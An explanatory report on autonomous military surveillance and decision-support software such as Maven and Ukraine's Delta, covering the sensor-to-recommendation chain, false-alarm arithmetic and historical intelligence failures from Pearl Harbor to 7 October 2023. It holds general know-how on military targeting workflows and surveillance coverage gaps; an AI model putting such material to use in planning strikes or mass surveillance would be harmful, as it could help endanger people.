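# Autonomous military surveillance across land, sea, air, space and cyber: what it can fix and where it fails

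## What these systems are and how they work from sensor to recommendation

Autonomous military surveillance systems are computer programs that take in data from many sensors, pick out objects and activity of military interest, alert the people responsible and suggest what to do next. Armed forces began building them because they were collecting far more data than their analysts could look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer on the best-known of these systems from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives two examples. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage around the clock, some of which nobody ever reviewed. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. The software is meant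 to reduce intelligence failures, which are harmful surprises or errors that happen because somebody missed, misread, failed to pass on or failed to act on a piece of information.

Militaries use the term intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) for collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area. *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Design for Great Power Competition* (Smagh, 2020), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the Pentagon's definitions. Surveillance is the systematic watching of places, people or things. Reconnaissance is a mission to obtain particular information, such as what an enemy unit is doing or how deep a harbour is. Intelligence is what analysts produce from the results of both. For example, a radar echo is data, "a large ship has stopped at this position" is information, and "the ship is probably interfering with a cable"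 is intelligence. Smagh also warns that ISR does not mean the US military senses everything that happens in an area.

Armed forces sort their operations and sensors into five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyber (computer networks). A sensor can sit in one domain and watch another. An imaging satellite, for example, photographs ships at sea from orbit, but its pictures do not show what other satellites are doing. A surveillance system may therefore use satellites without monitoring space, or run on a computer network without monitoring cyber activity.

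Every type of sensor has characteristic gaps.

| Sensor | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras (visible light and infrared) | Shape, markings and movement; heat at night | Anything under cloud, smoke, trees or a roof, and anything outside the frame |
| Radar | Position and speed of objects, by day or night and in most weather; some radars also form images through cloud | Identity and purpose; small objects among waves or buildings; surface objects beyond the horizon, for most ground-based sets |
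| Radio interception | The presence, type and often the location of a transmitter, sometimes the content of messages | Anyone who keeps silent; the content of well-encrypted messages |
| Sonar | Engine and propeller noise under water, or echoes from a hull | Very quiet vessels; sound that layers of warm and cold water bend away; anything in the air |
| Satellites (carrying cameras, radar or radio receivers) | Large areas, including countries that aircraft cannot enter | For satellites in low orbit, whatever happens between one pass and the next |
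| Network logs | Logins, connections and file transfers on computers | Machines that keep no logs; intruders who use a stolen password and look like staff |

### One ship through the chain

Suppose a 140-metre cargo ship called the *Corvina* is crossing a busy strait where data cables lie on the seabed. Like other large merchant ships, it broadcasts its name, position and course through a radio transponder, part of the Automatic Identification System. At 02:10 the broadcasts stop.

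A coastal radar is already sweeping the strait, a listening station is picking up pulses from the ship's navigation radar, and at 02:50 a radar satellite passes overhead. None of this requires manual operation, but people decided beforehand what to collect. In Smagh's account, operators in command centres assign collection tasks to particular platforms and sensors, so someone had to judge the strait worth a satellite pass.

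The next step is detection, in which software identifies an object or activity that appears to be present in the data. An image model trained on many labelled pictures searches the satellite image and marks a ship-shaped object with a confidence score of 0.87. The Maven Smart System displays such a detection in a yellow box on the user's screen. The software searches without human help, but CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for checking the label, though the interface makes the check quick.

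The system now has a radar echo, an image, some intercepted pulses and an old transponder report. Fusion software calculates whether one ship, moving at a plausible speed, could account for all four. If so, it joins them into a single track, a running record of where an object is, how it moves and what it probably is. An analyst reviews uncertain matches, for instance when two ships of similar size pass close together and the software may have swapped their identities.

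At 02:55 the officer on watch receives an alert, triggered by a rule that a person wrote in advance, perhaps "any ship that has been silent for thirty minutes and is within two kilometres of a cable". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in MetaConstellation, a product of the American data company Palantir. According to the company, MetaConstellation automatically notifies users when conditions they have set are met.

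When the officer asks for options, the software lists a patrol aircraft 25 minutes away, a drone with little fuel left and a coastguard cutter that would need over an hour, and ranks the aircraft first. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Maven uses the same kind of comparison, by time, distance and fuel, to rank the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target. The ranking can only use what is in the database, so if the cutter's crew is in the middle of a rescue and nobody has entered that, the software still lists the cutter as available.

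The commander then decides whether to send the aircraft or first have someone call the ship by radio, because on every sensor in the strait, a ship with a blown fuse can look the same as one on a sabotage mission.

A step can be called autonomous if it takes effect even when the person on watch does nothing. If it waits until somebody acts, the software is assisting. Some steps fall in between and go ahead unless somebody objects in time, which gives a person a veto but not control over the pace. In the strait, if the officer does nothing, the radar keeps turning, the image model keeps marking ships, the tracks keep updating and the alert still sounds, but no aircraft takes off. Whether the list of options appears unasked depends on how the designers set it up. A headquarters' rules can also determine whether a step is autonomous. If they hold back every detection until an analyst confirms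 it, detection there is assisted, even though another headquarters may run the same software without that check.

### The line between these systems and autonomous weapons

The systems described here are decision support systems, software that ranks, suggests or drafts options for a person who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without further human action once someone has switched it on. Wood and colleagues write that armed forces and businesses have used decision support of some kind since the 1970s, at first with hand-written decision trees and now with models that learn from data. They argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Decision support, for example, raises the problem of staff trusting a ranked list too readily, which is different from the problem of a weapon losing its radio link in flight.

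The two can still be closely linked. A Maven user can pick a target that software detected, compare the available strike options, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one interface. A procedural rule separates this from an autonomous weapon. Requests to strike go to the chain of command for approval, as *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes for the US Army. Software could skip that step if somebody changed the workflow. Some officers want less human involvement in the process. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work in NATO's Maven team, said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that machines must exchange data directly, with people involved only "when they have to". He added that people must keep enough agency to change course if the fight goes badly.

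### Counting the errors

Whether the alert about the *Corvina* deserves attention depends on how often such alerts are right. Suppose the software examines 10,000 ship tracks in a month, and 100 of those ships really are loitering over a cable with their transponders off.

| | Really loitering | Not loitering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts | 90 hits | 198 false alarms | 288 |
| Software stays silent | 10 misses | 9,702 correct silences | 9,712 |
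| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A hit is a real case that the software reports, and a miss is one it fails to report. A false alarm is an alert when there is no real case. (Soldiers also use "hit" to mean a target they have struck, which is a different count.) The base rate is the share of everything the system examines that is a real case, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 288, or 31%.

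So this software catches 90% of the real cases, wrongly flags only 2% of innocent ships, and is still wrong in more than two alerts out of three. The reason is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real cases that the software catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *h* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.02, a base rate of 1% gives the 31% precision above. If the behaviour is ten times rarer, at ten ships in 10,000, the same software produces about nine hits and 200 false alarms, and precision drops to roughly 4%. A precision figure from a trial with many targets therefore does not apply to a stretch of sea where targets are rare.

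Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The software in the table classifies 9,792 of 10,000 ships correctly, or 97.9%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99%.

A confidence score is the number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to each detection. Scores rank detections, but they are not automatically probabilities. A score of 0.87 can be read as "right 87 times in 100" only if someone has collected many detections that scored near 0.87, in conditions like those of actual use, and found that about 87% were correct. The alert threshold is the score at which the system alerts a person. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The officer on watch sees every false alarm on the screen, but misses go unnoticed until something goes wrong or someone checks the alerts against an independent record.

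### The Maven Smart System

The main fielded example began in 2017, when the US deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. He put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The team first worked mainly on software that recognises objects in drone video. Google was a partner until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" now refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that people log in to.

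Much of that platform took shape in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched one of the development events, describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers used the software, reported problems, and got a new version. At least 21 companies took part. The exercises covered the full targeting process, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to assigning the rest to firing units, and ended with live fire at practice targets. By Probasco's account, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US history.

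That comparison is the most striking figure in Maven's favour, but it compares output per member of staff in an exercise with that in a war, and it does not measure how often either cell chose wrongly. Army leaders later set a goal of a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites the reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. The feeds include drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Officials say about six million pages of text pass through the system each day. Users see the results on a single map, and their role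 and security clearance determine what they can open. Cukor has said that before such tools his colleagues spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems and giving commanders satellite images with detections in minutes instead of hours, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Both accounts are recollections of people who built or run the system, and the 97% looks like a figure of speech.

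In official descriptions, "fusion" often refers to the map itself, which can show a radar echo and a satellite detection side by side. In the strict sense, fusion means combining them into one estimate. Public descriptions of Maven establish much more clearly that it displays detections together than that it combines them.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a newer layer. They let users ask questions in ordinary English, search uploaded documents, or look for patterns across thousands of image detections. Anthropic's Claude was the model used at first. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A senior official later conceded that the department had been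 "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that connecting another to classified networks takes a lot of work.

Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that Palantir won a $480 million contract in May 2024 to take the system from a prototype with few operators to thousands of users in five of the military's major commands. A year later it had more than 20,000 users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) linked the rise since January to the war with Iran. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent line in the budget. The user totals give little indication of how heavily people use the system. The Marine Corps counted some 5,500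 Marines on it in the month before an August training summit, and one of their uses was filing routine situation reports.

### Ukraine, NATO, Britain and China

Ukraine's Delta was developed much closer to the front. It puts a live picture of the battlefield on soldiers' phones, tablets and laptops, and a companion system called Avengers detects targets automatically, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* records a ministerial order extending Delta to all the armed forces. Since early 2026 a module for managing drones has replaced two paper reporting forms. Delta now logs more than 6,600 struck targets a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional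 CJADC2 Technology?* says Delta's data is stored in the cloud on servers abroad, beyond the reach of Russian strikes, but units with a poor internet connection may struggle to use it. It adds that Delta is not fully integrated with Kropyva, another system popular with Ukrainian gunners. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use Delta. It gets the software without Ukraine's combat data, under the terms in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026).

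NATO runs its own version of Maven, which reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It has more than 10,000 users and can work with models from several companies, including France's Mistral. NATO officers told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns the data and the servers. They also said that if a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps it out of the targeting workflow, so no one has to remember the restriction.

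Britain's documented step is an August 2026 agreement that opens Ukraine's Avengers database for training British models. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who said the UK was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. The data is material for building detectors, which is still some way short of a fielded system.

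Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin discuss the American Maven system in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese military's newspaper. They credit Maven with real effect in combat but say its recognition gets worse under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage. They also warn that keeping secret data in one place makes it a tempting target, and that the system's output may overwhelm commanders. They give no figures and do not describe a Chinese counterpart, so the article is evidence of how Chinese military writers judge Maven but not of what China has built.

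### How much of the five domains they cover

Maven is the centrepiece of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American plan to connect sensors and commanders in every domain and across allied forces. CSIS judges that nobody has yet built the complete version. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

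Maven's coverage of land is the best documented, since the system developed around drone video, satellite imagery and Army targeting. The Navy and Air Force have joined the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but CSIS, Terrill and the U.S. Army do not name sonar among Maven's feeds. Their lists are open-ended, so it is unclear whether Maven tracks anything under water. The evidence is clearer for space. Defense Daily's *USSPACECOM Chief Tout’s Maven’s Role In Space Domain Awareness* reports that Maven is used in the operations centre of US Space Command, whose commander credits it with helping to keep track of adversary forces in orbit. For Delta, the ministry's examples are on land and at sea, namely the defence of Kyiv, the retaking of Snake Island and the destruction of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

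Cyber is the weakest case. Zhang and Li write that Maven already merges network data with the rest, but the same article lists cyber and electronic warfare functions among future improvements. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of US Cyber Command told senators that many of the command's missions depend on a separate suite of systems, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, and described a growing series of AI pilot projects. He did not mention Maven. This omission proves little by itself, because every major US command, including Cyber Command, now uses Maven. But access to the platform does not mean there is a feed of network logs that software searches for intrusions and links to ships and aircraft on the map, and no American official has publicly described one. If hackers broke into the cable operator's control room on the night the *Corvina* went silent,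 the warning would probably reach a different screen in a different command.

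## Working out which intelligence failures better sensing can prevent

A warning on the wrong screen is a different problem from a ship that no radar picked up, and more radars would solve only one of them. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, sets out a chain devised by the strategist Thomas Mahnken that helps to tell such problems apart. An enemy does something, and a state's intelligence services either pick it up or don't. Analysts read the data rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers receive that reading and choose whether to act, and those who act choose well or badly. Since reports often get lost between the analyst and the decision-maker, it helps to treat delivery as a link of its own and to put deciding and acting together. That leaves four questions to ask after any surprise:

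1. Collection: did any sensor, informant or intercept record a sign of what was coming?
2. Interpretation: did anyone understand what the sign meant?
3. Passing on: did that understanding reach someone with the authority to act, in time?
4. Response: did that person do something that could have helped?

Most surprises involve more than one broken link, so diagnosing them also means asking whether the outcome would have changed if one link had held and everything else had stayed the same. The relevant repair here is an automatic fused picture that reaches the people who need it.

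### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), gave the field its basic terms, signal and noise. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She argued that telling them apart is much easier after the event.

American officers had plenty of information to sort through before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, wrote to Navy leaders that Japan would probably strike Pearl Harbor first, from the air. On 27 November 1941 the Navy issued a war warning, though its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. The Navy also knew that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, often a sign that a country is about to abandon its embassies. The two commanders in Hawaii,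 Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, knew of the war warning. But they had orders to protect the sources by telling as few people as possible, and the Army's intelligence staff on the islands never received the warning.

U.S. Navy intelligence did not know where the Japanese carriers were before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The fleet kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic, and Lieutenant Commander Layton, a Navy intelligence officer, took the silence to mean the carriers were still in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, two privates at an Army radar on Oahu reported a group of aircraft heading for the island. As Copple recounts, the duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, assumed they were American B-17 bombers from the mainland. He told the privates to disregard them and did not radio the aircraft to check.

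Fusion software would have helped most with that radar report. It could have compared the echo with the bombers' flight plan, and a modern radar would have shown far more aircraft than the dozen or so that were due. With most of an hour's notice, crews could have manned their guns and fighters could have taken off, though most of the battleships would still have been in harbour. Software working from the same intercepts would have had no better information about the carriers than Layton did. At best it could have shown how old the last known position was and a widening circle where the ships might be. The Navy needed another sensor to find them, such as a patrol aircraft in the right part of the ocean.

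### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

In 1973, Israel could see the Egyptian army gathering at the Suez Canal but misjudged its purpose. Israeli planners counted on 48 hours of clear warning, enough to call up the reserves. Their intelligence services also assumed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack, a view known as "the Concept". The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched the Egyptian airfields. But Egypt had decided to send ground troops across the canal without an opening air campaign.

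In Copple's account, Egypt had also staged yearly invasion exercises near the canal since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would come to expect a troop build-up every year. About a week before the war, it announced a call-up of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it appeared to send 20,000 of them home. Israeli commanders realized on 5 October that Egypt was preparing to attack, and they ordered a partial call-up on the morning of the 6th, the day the war began.

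A fused picture might have shown how this build-up differed from earlier ones, and so recovered one of the two days of warning that Israel's plan required. But software trained on past years would have treated Egyptian divisions massing at the canal every autumn as normal. Officers who believed in the Concept would also have written the alert rules, probably to watch airfields.

Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, draws on a distinction by the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir. In a situational surprise, the victim misjudges the time or place of something it already thought possible. In a fundamental surprise, the victim's whole picture of itself and its enemy turns out to be wrong. Lanir classed the 1973 war as a fundamental surprise. Better sensing mostly reduces situational surprise, and it can even deepen fundamental surprise, because leaders who trust a sensor heavily have a reason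 to wait for its warning. Shapira, a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, notes that Israel's confidence in its early warning before the war rested partly on a secret means of collection that its leaders knew existed.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had several useful pieces of information but did not connect them. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the CIA knew by the spring of 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda operative, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them when they boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. In August, FBI agents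 in Minneapolis were investigating a flight student named Zacarias Moussaoui but had not seen the memo.

A routine automatic check of the names in CIA cables against visa and border records might have helped expose the September 11 plot, which no radar or satellite would have revealed. The check could have flagged two of the 19 hijackers well over a year before the attacks, though nobody can know whether arresting them would have led investigators to the rest. That morning, military air defenders had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking, the most they got for any of the four. A shared civil and military air picture would have given them longer, but someone would still have had to decide within minutes whether to shoot down a passenger airliner.

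### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October some 5,500 attackers crossed from Gaza into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to military findings reported by the news agency JNS. Israel had known for years of Hamas's plan, which it called Jericho Wall. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that intelligence officers found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the forces Hamas wanted to build. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out, and some of their warnings came up again in the weeks before the attack. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of the plan after the war had started. Some of the officers who reviewed it in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not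 tell how long Hamas had been working on it.

The new signs on the night of 6 October included dozens of SIM cards being switched on in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Officers found an innocent explanation for each of the five signs, mainly that similar things had happened before. Agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted the SIM cards because a similar number had been switched on in the same period a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Officers also explained several of the signs as Hamas being on its guard, since leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders.

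Few people had seen all five signs. Commanders kept the signs from soldiers on the border so that Hamas would not discover how Israel was listening. Nobody briefed the head of the air force. The offices of the prime minister and defence minister heard of the developments overnight, but aides did not wake either man.

Anticipating deception did not help much. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then at the General Staff, ordered preparations for war based on the Hamas plan, but none followed. He had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only through deception, for instance by disguising its preparations as a drill. At 3 a.m. on 7 October Finkelman, by then head of Southern Command, accepted the same kind of innocent explanation for Hamas's raised alert level.

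The military's inquiries disagree about how much anyone could have known. One of those published in February 2025 found that nobody had detected any sign in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". An expert panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 such inquiries, interviewed 80 officials and concluded that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025). The panel's conclusion is better supported, because the February inquiries themselves list the five signs of that night. A fairer finding would have been that hardly anyone read those signs as preparation for an invasion.

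Would a fused picture have changed the outcome? The investigators of that night thought that an alert was likely if a single authority had seen everything, which is the strongest official support for fusion in any of these cases. Some arithmetic shows what their judgement depends on. If the signs are independent of one another,

odds of attack after the signs = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₅,

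where each *r* is how many times likelier a sign is on the eve of an attack than on an ordinary night. Suppose that the odds beforehand are 1 to 5,000 and that every *r* is 3. One sign raises the odds to 3 to 5,000, and no duty officer would wake a general for that. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243, and the chance of an attack rises to about 5%, which would justify waking a garrison. But if all five come from one harmless cause, such as Hamas bracing for an assassination, together they count for little more than one sign and the chance stays below 0.1%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical model of an analyst's choice between warning and waiting, also allows for both independent and correlated signals. Fusion would therefore have put the five signs on one screen, but somebody still had to doubt the story that explained them all away.

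Secrecy would also have limited an Israeli system, because clearance rules like Maven's would have left soldiers on the border with the same gaps. There was also less to fuse than the volume of data suggested. Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence arm, concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and by policy did not track lower-ranking commanders. It supplied no location data on the attackers even while their phones and radios were operating inside Israel.

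Israel had built its border defence around a barrier and a dense array of sensors. This had made matters worse in one respect, because confidence in the barrier led commanders to station fewer troops behind it, Zitun reports. Hamas, meanwhile, had improved its ability to strike the observation systems with explosive drones. Some people in the military also seem to have trusted software too much. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Roni Numa, the retired general who leads the military's inquiry into its handling of the plan. He said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who know Arabic and the culture. He did not say how many units had acted on the idea.

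Nearly all of this comes from the military's investigation of itself, and Numa's mandate excludes the political leadership. The Jerusalem Post's *Emirati October 7 warning reportedly never reached Israeli security leaders* reports an allegation that the president of the United Arab Emirates warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu days before the attack. Netanyahu and officials from the Emirates and the United States deny it. If it were true, the warning would have reached the prime minister and gone no further. A bill for a state inquiry passed its initial vote by 65 to 50 in November 2026 but needs three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

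### Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers with small drones launched from inside Russia. The drones had travelled under the roofs of prefabricated wooden cabins, which lorry drivers unaware of the cargo delivered to places near the bases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the attack took a year and a half to plan and that Ukrainian operatives prepared inside Russia for months without detection, as Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025) reports. The raid hit four bases, and the drones meant for a fifth blew up on the way. Ukraine first claimed to have attacked 41 targets. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* reports that about a dozen aircraft were probably destroyed, citing foreign officials and satellite images.

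No public evidence shows that any Russian service had signs of the raid beforehand, so the failure appears to have been in collection. The Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' sneak attack offers lessons for US and Russia* blames Russian commanders' failure to imagine that bombers thousands of miles from Ukraine were vulnerable. The two explanations are compatible, because commanders don't assign sensors to look for a threat they have already ruled out.

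A fused picture of Russia's roads would have shown the lorries, but as ordinary lorries carrying cabins. To single them out, the software would have needed a rule about deliveries near bomber bases. Almost every alert from that rule would have been false, because sabotage is far rarer among lorries in Russia than loitering is among ships in the *Corvina*'s strait. Sensors around the airfields might have detected the drones after take-off, a few minutes before they struck. Shelters for the aircraft would have reduced the damage even without warning.

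### A correct warning that many disbelieved

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence collection and analysis both worked. At the end of October 2021 the CIA and MI6 sent memos to Kyiv with their new assessment, according to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that in November American officials showed European allies maps of the build-up and described where Russia would place its artillery and its ground, air and naval forces. On 18 February President Joe Biden said the invasion would come within the week, and it began on the 24th.

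Yet when the Americans set out the danger at a meeting of NATO intelligence chiefs, most of those present were sceptical. Copple writes that Germany and France were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. They had some grounds for doubt. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that people still remembered the American and British errors about Iraq's weapons before 2003. It adds that satellite images and open sources had put the build-up beyond dispute but left its purpose open to interpretation. According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence later judged that Putin decided almost at the last minute. If so, for most of that winter there was no final decision to detect.

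More images would have done little to persuade the doubters, who already accepted that the troops were there. The agencies that correctly predicted the invasion also misjudged how the war would go. The CIA and MI6 assumed a swift Russian takeover, according to a Taipei Times (2026) history based on more than 100 interviews. Sensors that can count tanks reveal little about how hard the other side will fight.

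The Biden administration tried to deter or at least disrupt Russia's invasion of Ukraine by publishing Russia's plans, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026). The warning did not deter the invasion, but it gave Washington time to line up sanctions that would normally have taken months to agree.

### Betts, Dahl and the limits of warning

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that nobody can abolish failures like these. He thought the worst ones come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who overlook data. He also argued that analysis and decisions affect each other, so a government cannot fix its intelligence without changing how it makes policy. In his view, the usual remedies either take time that leaders don't have or create new problems. For example, planning for the worst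 case keeps forces on constant alert until people stop taking the alerts seriously, and merging agencies closes the gaps between them but removes rival opinions.

Israel's experience is evidence for his view. After the 1973 war, an official commission called for more dissent in intelligence analysis. The military had "red teams", groups whose job was to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas, but at the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with it.

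The record of intelligence warnings makes them look less effective than they are. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successes may go unnoticed, since a disaster that doesn't happen attracts no attention. A warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads the attacker to call off the attack.

Erik Dahl's book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* tries to correct for this by comparing failures with successes. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research consortium, Dahl challenges the belief that warnings get lost in noise or that officials lack the imagination to "connect the dots". He finds that attacks fail when defenders have precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it. A review from Air University Press explains that he therefore disputes the usual reading of Pearl Harbor, arguing that the Americans there lacked tactical intelligence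 and responded poorly to what they had. Six months later, before the Battle of Midway, Navy codebreakers worked out the target and the approximate date, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had his carriers waiting.

Betts and Dahl can both be right, since Betts says that some surprises will always get through and Dahl says that defenders can stop more of them. They differ over what is usually missing. Sensors and fusion software are a good investment if it is precise information, but they help much less if it is a leader's willingness to believe. The cases here support both views. Nobody in Israel knew the hour and place of the attack on 7 October, which fits Dahl, yet the military's own investigators think that the available information was enough for an alert. In 2022 the warning was precise and early but convinced only some governments, so precision alone does not make leaders receptive. Dahl's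 argument also has a weakness here, because it is much easier to call a leader receptive after the leader has acted than to tell beforehand.

Shapira reports that Betts later distinguished warnings about technical facts, where the hard part is collection, from warnings about political choices, where the hard part is analysis. Software can help to establish technical facts, such as whether a column of tanks has left its barracks. But whether a president will order the column across a border depends on a choice he may not have made yet.

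Copple recommends that military planners build plans that start on ambiguous warning instead of waiting for certainty. Leaders have a reason to resist because, as The Cipher Brief observes, a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong visibly loses political capital and damages relationships. They risk less if the early steps require few resources. Doron Avital, a former commander of an Israeli special forces unit, told Lappin that the army had neglected the dawn alert, an old routine in which soldiers at outposts get up before first light and man their positions. The routine requires no intelligence, and it covers the time of day when Hamas attacked, 6:29 in the morning.

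### Failures and remedies

The table treats each failure separately, but a real case usually combines several, and improving one may achieve nothing until someone fixes another.

| Type of failure | Example | What automation can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: no sensor covers the activity | Ukraine's drones in wooden cabins; lower-ranking Hamas commanders | Search all existing data around the clock; show which areas have had no recent coverage | Find what no sensor has recorded; watch for a threat that nobody has thought to describe |
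| Collection: the record is out of date | The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, covered in a later section | Flag old entries and conflicts with newer images | Establish what a building is now without fresh evidence |
| Interpretation: noise hides the signal | The radar report on Oahu | Compare a detection with flight plans and past records; add up weak signs | Know whether several weak signs share a harmless cause that nobody has entered |
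| Interpretation: a false assumption | Israel's "Concept" in 1973 | Measure how a build-up differs from earlier ones; keep contrary evidence in view | Correct the belief that guided people's choice of sensors, training data and alert rules |
| Passing on: secrecy or separate organisations | The CIA and FBI before 11 September; the night of 6 October 2023 | Match names and records across databases; deliver an alert to every cleared user at once | Decide who may see a secret; connect databases that their owners keep apart |
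| Response: leaders doubt a correct warning | European governments in early 2022 | Show the evidence behind an assessment and how it has changed | Prove an intention; make a leader willing to act |
| Response: too few forces or too little time | The thin garrison on the Gaza border | Speed up the alert; list the forces within reach | Supply troops, shelters or routines that nobody prepared |

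## Detecting objects and activity in each domain, and resisting deception

Software that searches every image and signal around the clock is useful only if it recognises what they contain. Current detectors work well on data that resemble their training data, but often do much worse on other data. This is a serious weakness in war, because weather, terrain and equipment change and the enemy tries to avoid being recognised.

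### How a detector learns

In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) trained a ship detector small enough to run on board a satellite. An expert drew a box around each vessel in 68 satellite photographs of harbours, canals and busy coasts, and gave it one of 43 labels. The team cut the photographs into square tiles and discarded most of the tiles without ships, so that empty water would not dominate the training. They set aside about a tenth of the tiles for a final test.

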